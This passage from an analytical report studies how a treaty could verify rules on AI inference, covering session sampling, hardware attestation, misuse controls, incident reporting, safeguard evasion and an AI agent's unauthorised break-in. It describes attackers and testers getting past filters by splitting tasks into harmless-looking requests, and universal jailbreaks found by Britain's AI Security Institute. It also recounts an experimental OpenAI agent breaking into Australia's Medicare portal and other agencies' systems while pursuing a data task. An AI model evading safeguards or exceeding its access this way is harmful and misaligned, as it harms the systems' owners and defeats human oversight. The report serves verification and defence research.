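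Live checks slow the service down, and they require the verifier to put its tests on the operator's machines. An operator who copied the tests could adjust the model to pass them. If the verifier instead checks the records later in a separate facility, it can protect its tests and examine each exchange more thoroughly.

Some governments may accept inspection only after a delay, so that outsiders don't see records of their current activities. Harack and colleagues think that without a delay there might be no agreement. A delay matters less under a training limit, because a forbidden run can last for months and a check a few weeks late may still stop it. A deployed model may handle a request for help with a cyberattack in minutes, so a late check can only establish that the violation happened.

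### Checking a random sample of sessions

Repeating every request would roughly double the computing a service needs, so Harack and colleagues suggest checking a random sample. As with the gateway described earlier, the operator first sends hashes of the transcripts. The verifier chooses which transcripts to check only after receiving the hashes, when the operator can no longer rewrite the transcripts.

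Suppose the verifier checks a share s of all sessions, and m sessions break the rules. If the checker recognises every violation it sees, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^m.

| Share of sessions checked | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations | 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
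| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

A verifier who checks 1 per cent of sessions will almost certainly catch at least one of a thousand violations, but will miss all of ten violations about nine times out of ten. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one violation, the verifier would need to check about 26 per cent of sessions if there were ten violations, and 95 per cent if there were only one. This is why Harack and colleagues worry about uses that are dangerous even in small amounts.

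The formula does not include the total number of sessions, so ten violations are about as hard to catch among ten thousand sessions as among a billion if the verifier checks the same share. But checking 1 per cent means a hundred checks for ten thousand sessions and ten million for a billion.

Sampling works much better against an operator who breaks a rule systematically. Suppose a company saves money by turning off its filter for an hour every day. If traffic is steady, one session in 24 goes unfiltered, so 100 random checks have a 98.6 per cent chance of including at least one unfiltered session. The verifier needs only 100 checks whether the company handles a hundred thousand sessions or a hundred million.

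Random checks suit a duty to follow a set practice, such as running a filter on every request. They are a poor way to verify that no misuse occurred, because a handful of harmful sessions among millions would be a breach, and a random sample would probably miss sessions that the company itself might not know about.

### Recognising a violation

The formula holds only if the checker can always tell whether a session broke the rules. If the checker recognises only half of the violations it sees, the chance of catching at least one of ten violations in a 1 per cent sample falls from 9.6 to 4.9 per cent.

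False alarms may be a bigger problem. Suppose a service handles 100 million sessions a day and ten of them are harmful. A 1 per cent sample would contain a million sessions a day but, on average, only one harmful session every ten days. If the automated checker wrongly flags one innocent session in a thousand, inspectors would have to investigate about 1,000 false alarms a day.

Better software would reduce mistakes, but some cases depend on facts that are not in the transcript. Harack and colleagues give the example of using a model to find security flaws in software. A researcher who intends to help fix the flaws and a criminal who plans to exploit them might type the same request and get the same answer, even though the researcher's work may be legitimate and the criminal's is misuse.

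A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by allowing such requests only from approved users. Inspectors could then check each session against a list of accounts instead of guessing what the user intended. Someone would still have to decide whom to approve, and an approved user could still misuse the access.

Other rules that are easy to check would burden ordinary users more. Harack and colleagues mention that a plan could restrict a model to one language, because attackers sometimes get around safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. A program could check compliance almost perfectly, but the rule would exclude everyone who needs another language.

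Investigators can also start from a harm and try to trace it back to a model. If operators kept searchable fingerprints of their models' outputs, an investigator who found instructions for a weapon could look for a match. Harack and colleagues warn that a user can edit the text before using it, which makes matching much harder. The method would also require someone to keep a database covering everything the models wrote.

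Every verification method requires a person or program to examine what users typed. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to surveillance of communications and doubts that existing privacy laws clearly permit it. Harack and colleagues propose checking the records with programs that run on hardware both sides trust and release only the result. They think even a military could use such a system to show compliance without revealing anything else about its activities.

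A program could handle routine checks. But when it flags a serious violation, people will probably want to read the conversation before they accuse another country of breaking a treaty. The accused country will want to know what evidence supports the accusation, and the conversation may contain the secrets the system was supposed to protect.

Baker and colleagues note that showing compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Even if a perfect check confirmed that a company ran the required filter on every request, the company could still help someone build a weapon if the filter missed that person's request.

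### Receipts from the hardware

Some chips can already sign statements about what they run. They keep a program and its data in a protected area, measure the code when it starts, and sign the measurement with a secret key. Nvidia documents such features for its H100 and newer B200 chips. But Ansari found in May 2026 that none of the four large providers studied offered this signed evidence through the interfaces customers normally use to reach a model. Ansari thinks they could add it within two or three years, and that commercial decisions are a bigger obstacle than missing technology. A rival state would still have to worry about the many security flaws in these features.

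*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes stronger hardware, designed for agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which could read all the data and instructions going in and out. The guarantee processor could then sign claims about the AI chip's work, for example that a particular model produced an answer while a particular filter was running.

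The verifier could check the signature on such a claim without seeing the weights or the conversation. Guarantee processors in different enclosures could combine their claims, so that a job spread over thousands of chips would produce a single claim. If anyone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the secret key and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses inside the chip.

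Ansari describes a similar certificate for each answer, which would tie the output to the input, the weights and the secure environment in which the model ran. No provider in the study offers one, and Ansari puts it in a category that needs roughly five to ten years of research. Harack and colleagues' shorter forecast of five years is compatible with this, because they assume that governments make a serious effort and because a verifier who checks a random sample does not need a certificate for every answer.

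The hardware that Petrie and colleagues propose could also enforce rules. A developer could encrypt a model so that only certain enclosures could run it, and only with agreed safeguards in place. A country with no frontier developer could then use a foreign model privately on its own territory. The country could not copy the model or remove the safeguards, and the developer could not take the model away. This would suit a deployer state with few inspectors, because the hardware would prevent some violations that the state would otherwise have to find.

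Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is technically feasible. But the enclosures would have to resist tampering by governments, and every party would need to trust the factories that made them. Petrie and colleagues expect that early versions may have to be less secure and use simpler rules.

Zero-knowledge proofs could make it unnecessary to trust the operator's hardware. The operator would first commit to a set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it would supply a mathematical proof that those weights produced the answer from the given input. The verifier could check the proof without learning the weights or the input.

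Researchers have demonstrated this for small models. For frontier models, Ansari says the extra time and computing would be orders of magnitude beyond what is commercially viable, but cites no benchmark. Harack and colleagues also consider signatures from hardware the only kind of proof fast enough to use at scale.

Suppose, for illustration, that a proof takes a thousand times as much computing as the answer. Proving the million-token session would then take 2 × 10^20 FLOP, or nearly six days on one H100. An operator could prove one session in every 10,000, chosen at random, and use only 10 per cent more computing overall. That might expose a large operator who regularly ran an undeclared model, but if only ten sessions were harmful, the sample would have just a 0.1 per cent chance of including any of them.

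### Controls that companies already use

A treaty could start with the controls AI companies have today. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting how models run, using documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The mechanisms include counting the tokens each customer uses, identifying customers, filtering outputs and limiting how many requests a customer can make. Fifteen of the twenty rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially.

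Verification is further off than these controls make it seem. Companies built most of the controls to bill customers and stop them from misusing the service. A treaty partner would also need to know whether the company, or the government behind it, was operating the controls honestly.

Ansari therefore rated each mechanism against developers, deployers, users and people who fine-tune a model, at three levels of capability. The highest level includes states. For users and deployers, the number of mechanisms that Ansari rated adequate, out of twenty, was:

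| Capability of the adversary | Adequate against a user | Adequate against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

Ansari rated seventeen mechanisms as inadequate against a state-level deployer and three as partly effective. A state can run a model on its own servers, where it controls the counters, filters and logs. Two of the three partly effective mechanisms are signed evidence from hardware and signatures on the instructions that a model sends to other software. To defeat these, the state would have to compromise the system that protects the signing keys.

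The third concerned limits on the number of requests. Ansari argues that a deployer still needs a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This argument is less convincing, because a government that runs a model for its own purposes does not need commercial customers.

The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgement. A second rater independently assessed how close seven randomly chosen mechanisms were to being usable, and agreed exactly with Ansari on five. Weighted Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Without partial credit, it was 0.53. With only seven mechanisms, changing a single rating would move the 0.74 by about 0.13.

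Nobody repeated the ratings of the mechanisms against different adversaries, including states. A second rater might well have moved some mechanisms between "partial" and "inadequate". The broader conclusion seems safer, since it is hard to see how a filter could restrain a government that can switch it off.

Ansari's finding does not refute Harack and colleagues' forecast, because they assume that governments will build and install new equipment that both sides can inspect, whereas Ansari mostly assessed what companies already offer. Ansari also expects signed evidence to be more useful under an international agreement than under one country's laws, because the parties could set up a shared authority to check the signatures.

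A treaty would also have to specify what counts as a filter. Amazon sells a filtering layer that customers configure, and Google lets customers set thresholds for four categories of harm. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers. OpenAI offers a free moderation service, but customers have to send each text to it separately. If the treaty required only "a filter", an inspector might have to examine the AI company in one case and thousands of its customers in another.

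### Outside the data centre

Harack and colleagues acknowledge that rules on governed hardware don't show what other hardware is doing. This matters more for inference than for a high limit on training, because a small machine can run so much inference. MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without monitoring. At the average rate used for training, 16 chips could run about 2,800 of the million-token sessions a day. The real number is probably lower, since chips tend to generate text less efficiently than they train models, but one session may be enough to cause harm.

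The owner would still need a copy of a capable model. A treaty could require developers to keep every copy in a few secure places, but it could not recall weights already published. It could also forbid governed data centres from running unrecognised models. Harack and colleagues note that such a ban may be impractical because open models are widely used, and it would not affect a machine in someone's office.

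Ansari would fall back on controlling the chips when people run models without going through a provider. But the AI chip-tracking methods described earlier would not cover ordinary laptops, which can already run smaller models.

AI on devices that move around is also harder to verify. Harack and colleagues concentrate on weapons, where governments have the strongest reasons for secrecy. Inspectors could examine a drone to check which model it carries, whether its AI can fire without a person, or whether its processor is too weak for full autonomy. Each check probably requires physical access, which could also reveal how the rest of the weapon works.

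The owner could install a different model after the inspectors left. Harack and colleagues discuss hardware that would permanently tie one approved model to one device, but such hardware remains speculative. It would also stop the owner from updating the model, even to fix a fault.

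## How misuse prevention and access controls would be verified

To check whether a company prevents misuse, an inspector needs to know what the company is supposed to do. Companies that offer models over the internet usually identify customers, decide how much each customer may do, filter requests and answers, watch accounts for abuse, and suspend abusers. Each activity leaves a record, which the company itself usually keeps.

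| Part of the duty | Record it leaves | Who holds it | How it can be false or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying customers | Identity documents, payment details, registrations | The provider or a reseller | Stolen identities; front companies with genuine papers |
| Grading access | Applications, approvals, lists of permissions | The provider | Approvals without real checks; approved customers who share access |
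| Filtering | Filter versions and settings, logs of blocked requests | The provider, or a customer who configures the filter | A filter that is off for some accounts; no entry for harmful requests it missed |
| Watching accounts | Usage counts, stored conversations, alerts, case notes | The provider, a cloud company or the customer | Early deletion; abuse spread over several accounts or companies |
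| Suspending abusers | Account, date, reason, appeals | The provider | A few suspensions for show; abusers who return under new names |

Most identity checks are shallow. Ansari found that all four large providers tie requests to an account, but did not count this as the full "know your customer" check that financial regulators expect. Anthropic, for example, collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances. Stricter checks are practical for a customer who rents thousands of chips for months, but less so for millions of people who send short requests. They would also do little to stop a government, which can issue its hackers genuine passports in false names.

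AI companies often give more access to customers who spend more. OpenAI's usage tiers require payments ranging from $5 for the lowest paid tier to $1,000 for the highest. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its fourth. These limits stop a new customer from flooding the service, but a criminal with $1,000 can meet OpenAI's highest spending threshold. To prevent misuse, a company also has to vet what customers intend to do with their access. An inspector could check whether the company followed its vetting procedure more easily than whether applicants told the truth.

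### One model with two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of these safeguards for Mythos, which it offers directly only to people and organisations it has vetted. In June, Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described the same arrangement for the two models' predecessors.

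Fable's cyber safeguard has two stages. A probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic. It passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers the blocked requests.

The safeguards make a large difference to what a customer can do. In one test with safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic did not report a score for Fable 5.1. Fable's filters triggered consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that the model would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8.

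Fable and Mythos use the same model, so their training compute is identical. The filters use some compute of their own, but nobody could tell from the number of chips in a building whether the filters were on. Proof that the building ran the declared weights would not help either, because both products use the same weights.

A list of vetted customers would not show everyone who benefits from a restricted model. Every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Claude Security, a product in which Mythos 5.1 scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, so many organisations can benefit from Mythos without direct access to it. A treaty restricting access to such a model would have to specify whether this indirect use counted.

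### Who detected the GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of misuse that a provider discovered itself. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and concluded that the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

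The operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attacks into small technical tasks that looked legitimate individually, so a filter that checked one request at a time would have had little basis for blocking them. The activity was eventually detected because it was sustained.

Anthropic then used the volume, speed and pattern of requests to work out how the group operated. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several every second. Anthropic estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, while people mainly chose targets and approved important steps.

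The investigation took ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Anthropic does not mention any government noticing the campaign first. The evidence came from Anthropic's usage records, which covered only what the group did with Claude, so they would not have shown any part of the campaign that used another company's model.

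Anthropic published its conclusions without the logs and did not explain how it had traced the group to China, so outsiders cannot check the accusation from what it published. However, it had little obvious reason to invent a case in which its own product helped spies. If Anthropic is right about the sponsor, asking states to report misuse in their territory is also a problem, because the reporting state may have organised the misuse.

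### Auditing the records

An auditor could read the case files for a random sample of suspended accounts to check whether the company had good reasons for suspending them. The number of suspensions would be harder to interpret. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but these were only the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. A low number could also mean either good safeguards or poor monitoring, as with any count of known misuse.

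The same ambiguity affects Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that only one case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. That case concerned distillation, in which someone uses a model's answers to train another model. The low number may mean the stronger safeguards worked, but Fable 5 only came out in June, so abusers had less than three months to use it. Anthropic may also have missed some of them.

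The auditor would therefore also need to examine accounts that the company did not suspend, but the company may soon delete its records of them. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 days for certain advanced models, including Claude Fable and Mythos. An inspector who visited OpenAI once a year would find logs for about 8 per cent of the year.

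Some OpenAI customers can keep the content of their conversations out of these logs or arrange for the company to retain no data. This may be important to a hospital or law firm, but it leaves an auditor with no conversations to review. A treaty could require companies to keep records for longer, but this would also create a larger store of private conversations that someone could steal or misuse.

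In some cases, the customer holds the record of how a model was used. When a business uses another developer's model through Google's cloud, Google can log the requests and answers, but it writes them to a database that the business owns. An auditor who suspected the business of misuse would have to rely on that database.

Similar audits already exist. Anthropic publishes certifications under SOC 2 Type II, a standard under which outside auditors examine whether a company's controls worked over a period of time. These audits mainly concern data protection, but a treaty could apply the method to misuse controls. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires Anthropic to report publicly on content moderation, enforcement and complaints, but only for certain features of its Claude.ai chatbot. A treaty that copied this approach would need to cover business customers too, since they can build their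 own services on the model.

### Attesting that a safeguard is running

An auditor may have no way to confirm a written claim that a filter was on. Evidence signed by the hardware could help if providers offered it, but the signature would have to cover more than the model's weights. To distinguish Fable 5.1 from Mythos 5.1, it would also have to cover the probe, the second model, the threshold for blocking a request and the rule that decides which accounts are exempt.

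All of these may change often. If the verifier has to approve every new version, the company may have to leave a known weakness unfixed while it waits. If the company can change the software without approval, the signature only proves that some version of a filter was running. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their proposed hardware could stop working unless its owner regularly installed updates, for example every three months. That would eventually remove outdated rules, but three months is a long time to keep using a filter after someone has found a way around it.

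Attestation also cannot replace human checks. The hardware could confirm that an account was on the approved list, but not that anyone had examined the applicant's documents.

### Testing the service as a customer

A tester can check whether a deployer's safeguards work by opening an account, sending requests that the safeguards should block, and recording the answers. This requires no access to the data centre and no cooperation from the government of the country where it is located. Training limits can't be verified this way, because a developer that is secretly training a model isn't yet selling anything an inspector could test.

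Testing can also be cheap. tbreak (2026) gives Fable 5.1's price as $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. Suppose a tester sends 6,500 requests, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 1,000 tokens of output. The bill would be

6,500 × (2,000 × $10 + 1,000 × $50) / 1,000,000 = $455.

Long tests in which the model uses tools could cost a hundred times as much, or about $45,000. The scarcer resource is probably people who can attack the model and judge whether its answers are dangerous.

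Anthropic describes two contractors' tests of Fable 5.1, which give an idea of the work involved. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented flaws. It never obtained a complete working attack from Fable alone. In ten sessions, the testers got some help from Fable by splitting the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of those sessions ended in a working attack, but only because a less capable model supplied the crucial steps.

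GTG-1002 similarly hid its purpose by dividing up the work. Splitting an attack this way could make an audit fail even with complete logs, because Fable's provider would have a record of harmless-looking requests and the company behind the other model would have the incriminating part. An auditor might have to combine both companies' records to recognise the attack.

Another contractor, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got no output that anyone could turn into a weapon. If these had been a random sample of attackers' prompts, the result would suggest with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about 0.045 per cent of such prompts succeed (3 divided by 6,700). But attackers keep changing their approach until something works, and can then reuse it. The time a skilled attacker needs to get past the filter is therefore usually more informative than the share of prompts it blocks.

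### What Britain's AI Security Institute found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, directly measures the effort needed to break a model's safeguards. Its experts look for universal jailbreaks, techniques that get around the safeguards across a range of forbidden requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that the better-protected one took 40 times as much expert effort to break, with the time needed rising from minutes to several hours. The comparison applied only to certain kinds of malicious request. Protection varied between models, and AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

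In spring 2026 AISI tested the layered cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which included a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users and access based on trust. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied for the test, even in longer exchanges where the model acted as an agent.

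They needed six hours to develop it, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, even though it is an expert public institute and had OpenAI's cooperation.

AISI's procedure depends on that cooperation. Xander Davies, who leads its team of attackers, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the institute shares its results with companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. This is a sensible way to improve safeguards, but a treaty partner would want someone to repeat the test after the company said it had fixed the problems.

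AISI has had similar results in biology. It reports that its tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search, a safeguard that takes a human expert several hours to break may offer less protection than that time suggests.

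AISI's results suggest that every provider would violate a treaty that required unbreakable safeguards. But outside testers can tell a weak safeguard from a strong one, and can quickly detect when a service has none.

### Why a passed test does not cover every customer

The same model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message), 94.67 per cent of its answers were harmless. With the system prompt that Anthropic uses on Claude.ai, 99.53 per cent were harmless. Harmful answers were about eleven times as common without the prompt. Anthropic ran both tests without the extra filters in its live service, so neither figure represents what customers get. But a tester who used only the website could get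 a better impression of the model than one who connected to it through software.

Cloud companies can also add their own safeguards. Ansari notes that Google runs its own detector for child sexual abuse material on images that customers send to Anthropic's models through its cloud. This detector is separate from Anthropic's filtering, so a test of the model on Google's cloud would not show what protection customers have elsewhere.

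A company may also exempt some customers. Suppose it turns off the filter for one account in a hundred, chosen at random. A tester with ten accounts has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one without the filter, and would need about 300 accounts for a 95 per cent chance. But the company would probably exempt particular customers, such as a ministry or a large business, and a tester posing as an ordinary customer could open any number of accounts without finding the exemption.

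Exemptions can be official policy, as they were with Mythos 5.1. At launch, Anthropic gave access only to a set of US organisations, according to tbreak. An inspector in another country could test Fable as a customer but would have needed Anthropic's permission to test Mythos. The inspector could not have learned from Fable's answers who had access to Mythos.

If the company knows which accounts belong to testers, it can apply stricter filters to them. Testers could avoid this by working undercover, but a company that monitors accounts properly should suspend theirs for sending dangerous requests. The suspension would be good evidence that the company acts against obvious abuse, but it would also end the test. To continue, the testers would need new identities, which could mean evading the identity checks that the treaty required.

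The checks can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Suppose a tester fails to break a filter within an agreed time. That result is also relevant to other customers if signed evidence shows that the same version of the filter handled their requests. An auditor could then examine the list of exempt accounts and the reasons for each exemption. The company would still have to reveal which customers were exempt, and a government may not want others to know that its intelligence agency is one of them.

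### When there is no provider to check

These checks rely on a company that controls access to the model. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines do not have to register, keep logs or use a filter, and no provider can suspend them.

Some companies host open-weight models for others, and inspectors could check their accounts and filters as usual. Ansari notes that these external controls can survive fine-tuning, even when it removes the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests. But a customer who objects to the controls can download the same model and run it elsewhere, so the people most determined to misuse it are the least likely to stay with a host that follows the rules.

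Open weights do make a published model easier to test, because a government can examine it for as long as it likes and the developer cannot recognise the tester or give it a special version. But the result applies only to the published version, and anyone can modify their copy. Developers can try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026, AISI found that this was effective for open-weight models that work with proteins, but that the protection might not survive fine-tuning.

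Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that open models have been four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. AISI's estimate for cyber capabilities is similar. It found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

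If a gap of four to seven months also applied to Mythos 5.1, an open-weight model with similar cyber capabilities would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate is rough, because the gap varies between tasks and developers may not publish their strongest models. Even so, a treaty that relied entirely on providers' access controls might keep a dangerous capability from the public for only a few months.

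Inspectors could easily detect a breach of a ban on publishing such models, because a public download page is hard to miss. But by the time they found the page, people might already have copied the weights to machines the inspectors didn't know about.

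## How incident reporting would be verified

Inspectors may hear about damage done with a model even when they cannot find the machine it runs on. If a criminal uses a downloaded model to lock a hospital's files, the hospital will notice and can tell the authorities. A duty to report incidents can therefore draw on victims as well as AI companies. But the reports inspectors receive don't show how many incidents should have been reported, so inspectors have to find that out another way.

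### From the event to other governments

Several people have to act before a treaty partner learns of an incident. Someone has to notice that something went wrong and work out that an AI system had a role in it. The victim or the AI company then has to tell a national authority, and the authority has to tell other governments. Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 100 incidents in a year:

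| Step | Share that gets through | Incidents left | Why some drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 50% | 50 | The victim keeps poor logs, or the intruder changes nothing that anyone would miss |
| Someone connects it to AI | 60% | 30 | The logs show requests that a person could have sent |
| Someone tells the authority | 70% | 21 | The company fears a fine, or thinks the rule does not apply |
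| The authority tells other governments | 80% | 17 | The report goes to the wrong office, or officials want to keep it secret |

Suppose a second country has 200 incidents, but people there notice only a tenth of them. If the later percentages are the same, its partners will hear of about seven. The second country will look more than twice as safe as the first, despite having twice as many incidents. If it improved its monitoring until people noticed half of its incidents, its reported total would rise to about 34, and it would appear to have a crisis.

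A country that reports no incidents may have had none, may have missed them, or may have chosen not to report them. The verifier therefore needs to know how the country looks for incidents and what it does when it finds one.

Victims often struggle to connect an incident to AI. In a website's logs, requests from an AI agent can look like those from a person or an ordinary program. The AI company can see more by monitoring accounts, but if the attacker ran an open-weight model, there may be no company monitoring its use. Official statistics may not help much either. The Australian Signals Directorate, which defends the country's networks, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, 80 per cent more than before, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Hackers' use of AI and better detection may each explain some of the rise, but the total does not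 separate attacks that used AI from the rest.

### What current rules require

Existing reporting rules mostly bind the companies that build AI systems. The rules differ in how they define an incident and in their deadlines for reporting one.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Authority of the member state where it happened | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for some products |
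| EU AI Act and its code of practice, most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code, with 5 for a cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death after theft of a model's weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
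| New York's RAISE Act | Largely the same as California's | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| OECD common reporting framework | Incidents, and hazards that could lead to one | None | Whoever adopts the form | Published in 2025; voluntary |

Under the European and American rules, the reporting period begins when the company learns of the incident. A company that rarely searches its records will therefore have few deadlines to meet. An auditor checking whether a report was on time would need internal messages showing when staff first understood what had happened.

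The AI Act is the only one of these laws that also requires deployers to report incidents. A hospital that discovers a serious incident with a high-risk system must tell its provider and the authorities. The national authority must then inform the European Commission. Neither American law requires anyone to tell a foreign government.

The framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is a standard form for reporting incidents and imposes no duty to report. The form has 29 items, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it. A shared form would help a verifier tell whether two reports from different countries describe the same event.

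### The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance, Medicare. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not plan to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model's task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to Medicare's statistics portal and found that it could run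 instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and wrote to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

The Australian government later tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used them to reconstruct most of this timeline:

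| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia) | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox for security tips from the public | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email during a daily check of the inbox | 85 |
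| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the Signals Directorate | 89 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute | 93 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 96 |
| 24 September | Australians learn of the break-in from the government | 98 |

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) takes the date of Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI from the Guardian. If that date is right, the agency took 12 days to take up an offer, made in the original email, to brief its staff and supply evidence.

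For 55 of the 84 days before the email, OpenAI apparently did not know about the break-in either. It found out by reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. It began that review because in July other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Without that attack, the Medicare incident might have remained unnoticed in OpenAI's logs.

OpenAI then took another 29 days to write to Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

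A legal deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If the deadlines had run from 12 August, New York's 72 hours would have ended on 15 August, the EU code's five days on 17 August and California's 15 days on 27 August. Even with the New York limit, Australia would have waited 58 days. To shorten the rest of the delay, a rule would have to make companies search their records for incidents at set intervals.

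It is also doubtful that any of these deadlines applied. SB 53 was in force and OpenAI is based in San Francisco, but nobody was hurt, and the law reserves "catastrophic risk" for events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. The EU's code has a category for cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear whether it would cover an unreleased model breaking into an Australian website. Companies in Australia could choose whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a reporting law.

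### Errors and omissions in a report

A report may also be wrong. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. The later statement relayed by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but checking only whether a report arrived on time would miss the discrepancy. The EU's code is better here because it asks companies to update their first report and submit a final one.

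OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian agencies. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve statistics, and OpenAI could not say how much of this the public was meant to see. At the crime statistics bureau of New South Wales, a model used a public map tool and received internal logs along with the public data. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said all three contacts appeared normal and involved public information, according to the Cypriot outlet Politis, in *Συναγερμός στην Αυστραλία*. Officials could reasonably differ on whether to count one incident here or four. If a treaty left the definition of an incident to each government, two countries with the same events could submit very different totals.

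The location of the incident is just as ambiguous. The damaged server was Australia's, but the model and its logs belonged to an American company. If each state had to report incidents "in its territory", each government could think the other was responsible. The model was also not in public use, so a duty that covered only deployed models would not have applied to the break-in.

### What Australia did not see for itself

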